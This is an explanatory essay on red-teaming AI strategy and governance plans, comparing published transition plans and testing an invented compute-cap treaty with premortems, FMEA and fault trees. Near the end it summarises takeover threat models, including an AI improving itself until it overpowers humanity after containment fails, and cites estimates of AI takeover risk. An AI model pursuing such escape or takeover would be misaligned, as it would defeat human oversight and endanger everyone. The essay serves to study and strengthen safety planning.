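# Red-Teaming AI Strategy and Governance Plans

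## What does it mean to red-team a strategy, and which AI plans are there to test?

Red-teaming means assigning people to attack a plan, a system or a judgement to find its faults before anyone relies on it. The name comes from military games. In the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the early nineteenth century, blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s, and after the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up training centres where officers learned to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. AI developers later adopted the term, mostly in the narrow sense of trying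 to make a chatbot misbehave.

Strategy red-teaming uses the term in its older sense, an organised search for ways in which a plan of action would fail. In AI governance, the plans to test are transition plans, which are published proposals for getting from today's AI to much more capable AI without a catastrophe. Under these plans, governments would sign treaties, companies would give up profitable work, and rivals would let each other's inspectors into data centres. Governments would probably get only one attempt at any of them, which is a good reason to look for faults before carrying one out.

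### Criticism, model testing and strategy red-teaming

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of "structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" to reach a better-informed decision or produce something more robust. It lists stress-testing a plan as one use. The ministry distinguishes a red team from a red cell, which takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or another interested party. A planner could use a red cell to anticipate how Beijing might respond to a proposal, and a red team to test whether the proposal is sound. According to Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming* (2023), the ministry has an office where independent people test defence strategies before they are carried out.

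Many people criticise plans without red-teaming them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, announced a long plan called *AI 2040*. One commenter on the announcement objected that the plan did nothing to slow research into more efficient learning algorithms. Another replied that this was overstated and quoted passages of the plan. The first commenter then admitted to having only skimmed the document. One of the plan's authors also joined the discussion. The objection was serious, because restricting giant data centres may not be enough if researchers find a way to do without them. But nobody was responsible for pursuing it to a conclusion or recording whether the plan survived it.

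*Local detours on a narrow path* came out of a red-teaming sprint run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The sprint supplied the target, ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, and the author chose to examine how the proposed treaty would fare inside China's one-party system. Red-teaming differs from ordinary criticism in that it is organised, has a fixed target and is meant to produce something the planner can use. Majumdar and colleagues put most weight on the last of these. They argue that the exercise is only a performance unless somebody tracks the issues, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

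It is less clear that red-teamers must be outsiders. The Ministry of Defence's definition includes the word "independent", but because formal red teams take time and money to assemble, the same edition of its handbook shifts the focus to a "red team mindset" that planners can apply to their own work. A planning group that spends an afternoon attacking its own draft by a set procedure is therefore doing strategy red-teaming, though its lack of independence is an obvious handicap.

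Model red-teaming means attacking an AI model or its safeguards to see whether they can be made to fail. Majumdar and colleagues complain that this search for flaws in finished models has displaced red-teaming's original purpose, which was to question a design's assumptions before anyone built it. They would add a "macro-level" exercise that starts at a system's inception, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. That is closer to strategy red-teaming, but it still tests an AI system and the organisation around it. A strategy red team tests a course of action that depends on people who have not yet agreed to it. It also cannot measure how often a treaty would fail by running it repeatedly, as testers can with an attack on a model.

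### The published plans

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a response that, if AI carries a risk of extinction, aims to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable and coordinated. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from developing AI that humans cannot control. This is meant to produce a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep these measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers use the time to develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design. ControlAI qualifies its claims for Phases 0 and 1 with the words "with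 correct execution", and a red team would naturally start by testing that condition. The group has since added *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to get the measures adopted, and has drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies mainly on deterrence and does not depend on a treaty. A state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the project, and the expectation of sabotage keeps both from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The means range from espionage and covert tampering with a training run to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. The strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors,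 and competitiveness, which includes making high-end chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan.

The most legally detailed of the plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence built by present methods likely to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fifteen-article draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty works mainly by restricting compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a training run. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, owners must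 also move any cluster stronger than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into monitored facilities. The limit is this low because even 16 H100s could reach the prohibited threshold in about four years, if each ran at half its rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The rest of the draft deals with what compute limits miss. It restricts research that would make training much cheaper or verification harder, protects whistleblowers, and gives a state five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. Penalties start with sanctions and can escalate, in the extreme case, to targeted cyber or military action. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, opening some paths to authoritarian abuse and risking leaks of secrets through inspections.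 They believed in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026 and quoted its call for a "verified slowdown". The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that auditors from both countries can enter. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they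 pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and those systems spend the following years working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that people can trust. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, humans hand some final powers of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI.

*AI 2040* differs from MIRI's draft in two ways. Developers publish their algorithms and training code so that outsiders can check the safety work, but keep the trained models secret. Each state also builds its new data centres where the other could easily attack them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that the owners would destroy the chips themselves if the deal collapsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this arrangement a version of MAIM. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the planners writes that a colleague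 gives such a slowdown about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The same planner sees about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to respond. These estimates are subjective, but a red team can use them to see where the planners already expect trouble.

All four plans need a great deal of political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will is available. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company that mostly does not care, and Plan E involves almost no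 effort. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover rise from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. He would put most present effort into Plans C and D because he considers those circumstances more likely. *AI 2040* uses similar letters and adds a Plan S, which would shut down frontier development.

Companies also have their own plans. In a safety framework, a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and says which safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches them. A framework covers one company instead of the world, but a red team can attack it in the same way, because it relies on assumptions, such as that tests will detect the capability in time, and assigns duties to people who may have reasons not to perform them.

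### A sample plan, and what counts as a finding

The published plans are long, and a much smaller one makes it easier to see what each method does. The sample plan is an invented agreement between two states that lead the world in AI. It has four clauses:

1. Neither state trains, or lets anyone on its territory train, an AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. (GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model above that line.)
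2. Each state declares to the other every site that holds more than 1,000 advanced AI chips.
3. Each state admits the other's inspectors to the declared sites.
4. A state that discovers a breach may demand an explanation, then stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to the other, and finally leave the agreement.

A finding is a specific fault that the planner can check and act on. It may be a false assumption, such as the one in clause 1 that a fixed limit on compute stops capability from increasing. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same compute over time, which is why their draft also restricts research. A finding may also be a missing step. Inspectors see something odd under clause 3 and a state retaliates under clause 4, but no clause specifies who weighs the evidence in between.

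Some findings concern motives. The state that is behind gains from the sample plan because it stops losing ground. *AI 2040* gives a similar reason for expecting China to sign its deal. The leading state gives up an advantage, and a new government there might want it back. A useful finding about defection has to specify who would defect, when, and what they would gain.

Clauses 1 and 2 contradict each other, because a state could break the cap at a single undeclared site. The agreement doesn't require a state to declare a site with just under 1,000 H100s. At half their rated speed, those chips perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁵ operations in 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or less than eight months.

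The last kind of finding is an unplanned side effect. The sample plan limits training runs but not the number of chips, so both states may keep building data centres to run the models they have. If the agreement then ends, the race resumes with far more compute than before. The AI Futures Project's writers call such a stockpile "dry tinder", and for that reason they want the chips destroyed if a deal fails.

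Many objections to transition plans do not meet this standard. Mowshowitz's list of the ten most common objections to *AI 2040* opens with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it, and he answers both with "Not with that attitude." Neither side says who would refuse what. The planners also already acknowledge the problem of political will. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. An objection about political will becomes a finding once the critic identifies which ministry, company or legislature would refuse, and which clause it would reject.

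The methods for producing findings differ mainly in who does the work and what they start from.

| Method | Who does the work | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The planners and their colleagues | The plan, and the supposition that it has already failed | Reasons for the failure |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Analysts who know the parts | A list of the plan's parts | A table of how each part can fail, with what effect and how detectably |
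| Fault tree | Analysts | One unwanted event, such as a secret training run | A diagram of the combinations of causes that lead to it |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Analysts | A map of who instructs and monitors whom | Unsafe instructions and missing feedback |
| Scenario scrutiny | A writer or small team | The plan and a realistic starting point | A detailed story, and the places where the plan ran out |
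| Wargame or tabletop exercise | Players in the roles of states, companies and others | Roles, rules and an opening situation | A record of decisions and their consequences |
| Outside review | Critics with no part in the plan | The published text | Written objections |
| Review with inside access | Reviewers whom an organisation admits | Internal documents and interviews | An assessment, sometimes with passages withheld |
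| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree | A disputed claim and rules agreed beforehand | A joint account of what divides them |
| Language-model critic | An AI model, with people to check it | The plan's text and instructions | Candidate faults for people to sort |

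## Do premortems and appointed critics find faults that planners miss?

People who have spent months on a plan tend to be poor critics of it because they want it to work, and a junior colleague with doubts may keep quiet. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to address both problems. In a premortem, the planners assume that their plan has already failed and explain why. An older remedy is to appoint a critic, usually called a devil's advocate. A planning group can try either method in an afternoon without outside help.

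### How a premortem works

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise for a team that already knows the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until the list is complete. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. McDermott (2023) advises closing the session with another round, on how to prevent the failures.

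Having participants write before they talk keeps the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else. Pretending that the plan has failed also makes criticism easier to voice, because the leader has asked for it. Without that request, someone who raises doubts can look disloyal, even when a colleague has asked what might go wrong.

Klein describes two premortems. In one, for a project preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other, an executive attributed a research project's imagined failure to a corporate review that would come before the team had time to make its business case. Nobody had mentioned a deadline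 in the 90-minute meeting beforehand.

Both success stories come from the method's inventor. In each, somebody in the room already knew about the problem, which suggests that a premortem can bring out what a team knows but isn't using, though it can't help much with problems nobody there knows about.

### The sample plan, after its collapse

For the sample plan, the room should hold a few of the officials who would negotiate it, a lawyer, a chip engineer and someone who has carried out inspections. The leader tells them that the agreement came into force, lasted three years and collapsed. Their lists might include these six stories, each of which suggests a change:

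1. A developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the cap, and later trained the same model for as long again. Its lawyers called this two runs. The other state added them up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and called it a breach. Clause 1 should count all the computation behind a model, including any spent on an earlier version.
2. A company based in one of the two states rented chips in a third country and trained there. Clause 1 covers only the signatories' own territory. It should also cover companies based in either state, wherever they train.
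3. The leading state broke the cap, and the other state had no chips or chip-making equipment to withhold, because it had always been the buyer. Clause 4 needs a penalty that each state can impose on the other.
4. A host government caught an inspector copying chip designs and suspended all visits, which never resumed. Clause 3 should specify what inspectors may carry, and let a state expel one inspector without stopping the inspections.
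5. Inspectors reported an unexplained jump in a site's electricity use. Their own foreign ministry held the report back for four months because a trade summit was coming up. Clause 3 should set a date by which every report goes to both governments.
6. The ministers who had negotiated the agreement left office, and their successors let the inspectors' budget lapse. Both states should pay for ten years of inspections when they sign.

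A premortem should bring out stories like the one about the foreign ministry, because it is about a fault on the planners' own side and few officials would raise it in an ordinary meeting. The budget story resembles one in Klein's article, where an executive at a very large company imagined that a billion-dollar sustainability project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

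Some of the changes conflict. For example, strict limits on inspectors' equipment would make it harder to establish how much computation went into a model. Somebody still has to redraft the clauses as a set and rank the stories, because the list doesn't show which failure is most likely.

### More reasons, less confidence, better decisions

A premortem might lead people to list more faults, make them less confident in the plan, or help them make better decisions. Most of the experiments measured one of the first two.

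The best-known figure comes from Klein's article, which credits Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) with finding that prospective hindsight, which means treating a future event as if it had already happened, makes people 30 per cent better able to "correctly identify reasons" for what happens. Collins, in *The premortem*, checks this against the original study and finds that it overstates the result. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who imagined an event as having certainly happened produced about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the study does not support the word "correctly". Judging whether the reasons were correct would have required a real event with known causes.

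Practitioners also count the reasons a plan might fail. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* describes almost eight years of premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States, where teams listed as many as 60 risks in half a day. A list that long can still be mostly padding.

The strongest evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as quality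 risks. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

The torpedo scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether a team had found the dangers that the original planners missed. The premortem teams did better on this as well. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the work, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, but it comes from one engineering case. Skill at finding faults in a fuse may not help a team foresee that a treaty will fail because a government changes its mind.

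Studies fairly consistently find that premortems reduce confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza under one of five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. The researchers attributed this both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing on reasons for it. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar effect with 53 students, using a university's plan to give everyone five days to change their password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large effect (d = 0.81). In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference.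 The researchers also credit the method with better idea generation, but they measured only confidence and understanding, and left reasons and solutions to later studies.

A drop in confidence is an improvement only if the person was overconfident. Nobody knew whether the H1N1 plan would have worked, so the experiment could not show that the students' judgement had become more accurate. Their confidence also recovered once they had thought of solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. That rise might be justified if the solutions were good. But a team that has just fixed six problems in the sample plan may also feel safer than it should, because it has dealt only with the six failures it happened to imagine.

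*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again reduced confidence, but it also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the other participants to do anything to improve their results, such as more research or revising a prediction. In a session on the sample plan, the same tendency would lead planners to write many stories in which the other state cheats and few in which their own ministry hides a report. The leader could correct for this by asking everyone to write at least half their reasons about their own side.

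Limited evidence suggests that premortems improve performance. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six timed field exercises, using the premortem for half of them and a standard military procedure for the other half. They committed fewer fouls and fixated less on a single approach when they used the premortem, and they took no longer. This is encouraging, but the exercises were short and the cadets controlled most of what happened in them. No comparable test exists for a plan that other governments have to carry out over years.

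### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate attacks the plan and its assumptions but does not have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second group takes the same facts, reverses the plan's main assumptions and builds a rival plan, and the two groups debate before anyone decides. A devil's advocate for the sample plan might argue that inspectors cannot verify how much computation a training run used. A group doing dialectical inquiry would start from that claim and draft a different agreement, perhaps one that limits the number of chips each state may own. The two groups would then debate whether inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can check training runs.

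Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled laboratory experiments that compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with simply giving decision-makers an expert's recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the recommendation alone. Dialectical inquiry showed no reliable advantage over the recommendation alone, even though it takes much more work.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, asked whether an assigned critic does as much good as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant judged a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been prepared by the experimenters. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In one condition the third person agreed too. In the others the third person argued for a high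 sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for a high sum were identical, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of the arguments they had read.

The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether it would help if people knew what the advocate really believed. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the assigned view, one known to reject it, and one whose own view was unknown. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three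 advocates did. Even the advocate known to hold the assigned view did worse, apparently because people knew the role was assigned.

Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible, because he compared an appointed critic with no critic and she compared one with a real opponent. A planning group that can find no opponent should still appoint a critic. But if an official in the export-control office already thinks clause 4 is a mistake, the group would do better to invite that official than to ask a supporter to play the critic. Premortems, which Nemeth and colleagues did not test, fall somewhere in between, because participants imagine the failure but may believe the reasons they give for it.

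### The record in intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have used similar methods on a much larger scale. These structured analytic techniques are set procedures for thinking through a problem, and the agencies expanded their use after misjudging whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques worked. The few older experiments gave mixed results. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College reported that structured hypothesis testing had markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every explanation and look for evidence against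 each. The technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence, which suggests that a standard procedure may not correct experts' assumptions.

For the RAND Corporation, Artner and colleagues also reviewed 63 finished intelligence products. The minority that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others. The techniques may not explain the difference, since analysts who choose them may already be broader thinkers or may save them for broader questions. Analysts can also consider more outcomes without judging them correctly.

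Reviews disagree about devil's advocacy. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it failed to make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they preferred. In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy, brainstorming and the analysis of competing hypotheses are effective. He also found that conflict tends to improve analysis and that working face to face makes people less creative. The latter finding is a reason to keep the silent writing at the start of a premortem.

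These techniques can only help if analysts use them, and in Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third had never used any. Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Analysts used the techniques more if they had been trained in them and thought them valuable.

### Premortems of AI plans

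Almost no premortems of AI transition plans have been published. The nearest equivalent is the *AI 2040* planners' own account of how Plan A could fail. In an online discussion of AI strategy, one commenter wrote a few lines resembling a premortem, predicting racing between developers (90 per cent), then a breakdown of coordination (90 per cent), then a failure to adopt better systems once somebody had found them (85 per cent). The commenter suggested proving small coordination systems in practice and then scaling them up. This is sensible, but it doesn't address a particular plan, so it doesn't show planners which provisions to change.

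BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, has published eleven methods for building a safety plan. None is a premortem, but two are similar. One is to write stories in which AI goes well and work back to what made that possible. This is the reverse of a premortem, and the students in Keysor and colleagues' experiment who imagined success did not lose confidence, unlike the premortem group. The other is to list risks, turn each into scenarios, break the scenarios into steps and look for a way to block every step. About five risks produced 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. BlueDot found that the process favoured small fixes over larger changes, and that many of the fixes conflicted. A premortem of a full-length treaty would probably have the same problems.

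Planners may also have run premortems and kept them private. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the method for American national security strategy, but warn that news of a session could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. They also warn that participants could use the exercise to weaken a plan, or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They therefore held their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. Officials probably speak more freely under those conditions, but without a record nobody can later check which predicted failures came true or whether the planners responded to them.

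## Can engineers' hazard analysis be applied to a governance regime?

A premortem depends on what the participants happen to think of. Engineers who design reactors and aircraft use slower methods, in which an analyst follows a set procedure to work through a system and record how it could cause harm. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the system's parts, a fault tree starts from the accident, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the instructions and reports that are supposed to keep the system safe. A treaty has parts, can fail, and consists largely of instructions and reports, so an analyst can try all three methods on the sample plan.

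### FMEA: a table of failures

Aerospace and car companies have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps. A team drawn from several professions maps a process as a flowchart, lists the ways each step could fail, and gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. The scores rate how bad the effect would be (severity), how often the failure would happen (occurrence), and how hard it would be to notice (detection). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

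A short FMEA of the sample plan might look like this. The scores are invented.

| Part of the plan | How it could fail | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 3, inspections | Inspectors can count chips but cannot tell what the chips are computing | A run above the cap passes as ordinary business at a declared site | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
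| Clause 1, the cap | A company splits one run across several undeclared sites | Only the company knows that a model above the cap exists | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Clause 4, penalties | The governments disagree about whether the evidence shows a breach | Chip sales continue while the run finishes | 7 | 5 | 3 | 105 |
| Clause 4, exit | A state leaves overnight and puts all its chips into one enormous run | The other state has a few weeks to respond | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
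| Clause 2, declarations | Owners move chips between sites and the list goes out of date | Inspectors waste visits on half-empty buildings | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Going clause by clause is useful even without the scores. For instance, the first row separates finding the chips from checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, two tasks that the sample plan conflates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats them as different goals. Clauses 2 and 3 get inspectors into the right buildings, but no clause specifies what they should measure there.

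The numbers in the last column are much less useful. An overnight exit (10 × 2 × 5) and an out-of-date list (4 × 5 × 5) both score 100, although the first could end in disaster and the second is a nuisance. They tie because multiplication treats a severity of 10 as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, when the scores are only ranks and nobody has established that ratio.

Any other numbers in the same order would express the same ranking. If the team squared its severity scores, the overnight exit would come to 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 and the out-of-date list to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400. If it squared the occurrence scores instead, the exit would come to 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 and the list to 4 × 25 × 5 = 500. The order of priority reverses even though the team's opinions are the same in both cases.

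Shebl and colleagues report further problems with the arithmetic. Three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products, so 88 per cent of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. The products 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. A small disagreement about one score can also have a large effect when the other two are high. If one official gives the overnight exit a 3 for occurrence instead of a 2, its product rises from 100 to 150 and it ranks above the dispute about evidence.

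Real teams disagree by far more than a point. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which covers lung radiotherapy at a British centre, staff scored 34 possible failures separately before they met. For 17 of them, scores on at least one scale varied by more than five points. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different procedures for combining individual scores ranked the same failures differently. They recommend that teams settle scores by discussion so that members hear one another's reasons.

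Clearer wording also helps scorers agree. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists from several institutions at first gave the same failures different scores, partly because they interpreted the descriptions differently. Their scores moved closer together after they rewrote each failure as a concrete scenario. For a treaty team, that would mean replacing "inspections fail" with something like the first row of the table. The physicists also tried a newer priority scheme that gives more weight to severity. The top seven failures were the same as with the multiplied scores, but some overlap was inevitable because both schemes used the same underlying scores.

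### Two hospital teams on one process

A planner who commissions an FMEA may want to know whether another team would find the same faults. Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team separately analysed how its hospital prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams mapped the process in much the same way, and a researcher who followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks recorded the same main steps.

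The two teams each identified 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, which suggests that there were others neither team had thought of. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have sent money and staff to different problems.

The researchers then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

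The teams' scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with the ratings in the incident reports either. That is weaker evidence against FMEA, because staff fail to report many incidents, and those who do report them already know how much harm resulted. The teams' failure to identify skipped doses is harder to explain away. A team that goes through a process step by step may concentrate on steps done badly and overlook the possibility that a step is skipped. Treaties pose the same problem, because an inspection that nobody schedules leaves no record of a failure.

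The hospital staff were analysing something they did every day. Nobody has ever carried out an agreement like the sample plan, so treaty experts would have less experience to draw on and would probably disagree more. A planner would do better to commission two short FMEAs from separate teams than one long one, and to pay particular attention to failures that appear on only one list.

### A fault tree for a covert training run

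FMEA deals with failures one at a time, but a secret training run succeeds only if several things go wrong together. To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must happen to produce the event above it, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The study's analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the results.

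For the sample plan, take the event "a covert training run goes unstopped". A state must have hidden enough chips for the run, AND the plan's safeguards must fail. The safeguards fail if the other state does not detect the run, OR if it detects the run and does not respond effectively. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of hidden chips is 0.2, the chance of non-detection is 0.3, and the chance of no effective response after detection is 0.4. The chance of the whole event is then

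0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.116.

The 0.7 is the chance that the other state does detect the run, which has to happen before its response can fail.

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of causes that is enough to produce the event. This tree has two:

- hidden chips and non-detection;
- hidden chips and no response.

Hidden chips appear in both, so a measure that reliably prevented a state from hiding chips would block every route to the event in this tree. The tree also lets a planner compare partial improvements. Halving the chance of hidden chips would reduce the total to 0.058, compared with 0.098 for halving the chance of non-detection and 0.088 for halving the chance of no response. On these figures, agreeing in advance on how to respond to a breach would help slightly more than making breaches easier to detect. This conclusion depends on invented numbers, but without the tree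 the planners might not have thought to compare the two.

So far the calculation assumes that the causes are independent, meaning that one is no more likely when another has occurred. Politics often violates that assumption. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of a political crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan. During the crisis the inspectors go home or their governments ignore them, so either detection or response is certain to fail. Each state also has more reason to keep chips in reserve, and the chance of hidden chips rises to 0.5. The chance of an unstopped run during a crisis is therefore 0.5, and the overall chance is

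0.9 × 0.116 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.154.

The total has risen by a third, and almost a third of the new total comes from a crisis with only a one-in-ten chance of happening.

Some of that increase occurs because a crisis makes each cause more common. Averaged over calm and crisis, the chance of hidden chips is 0.23 and the chance that the safeguards fail is 0.622. But multiplying these averages still gives only 0.143. The rest of the increase occurs because states are most likely to have hidden chips when the safeguards have failed.

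The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows as a plan adds more of them. If three safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing and are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a single crisis that defeats all three, that chance rises to at least one in twenty. A treaty with overlapping inspections, satellite monitoring and whistleblower protection could look very safe and still depend on two governments continuing to talk to each other.

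Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues discuss, handle such connections better. An analyst specifies how the probability of each event depends on others, and can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. A crisis would appear once in the diagram, with arrows to hidden chips, detection and response. However, experts have to estimate many more probabilities, including some for situations that nobody has seen, and Jackson and colleagues say that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get.

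*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents the best-known fault tree in AI safety, which assigns no probabilities. The catastrophe it analyzes is an AI improving itself until it overpowers humanity. This happens only if all six conditions hold: such a process is possible, somebody builds the initial AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting.

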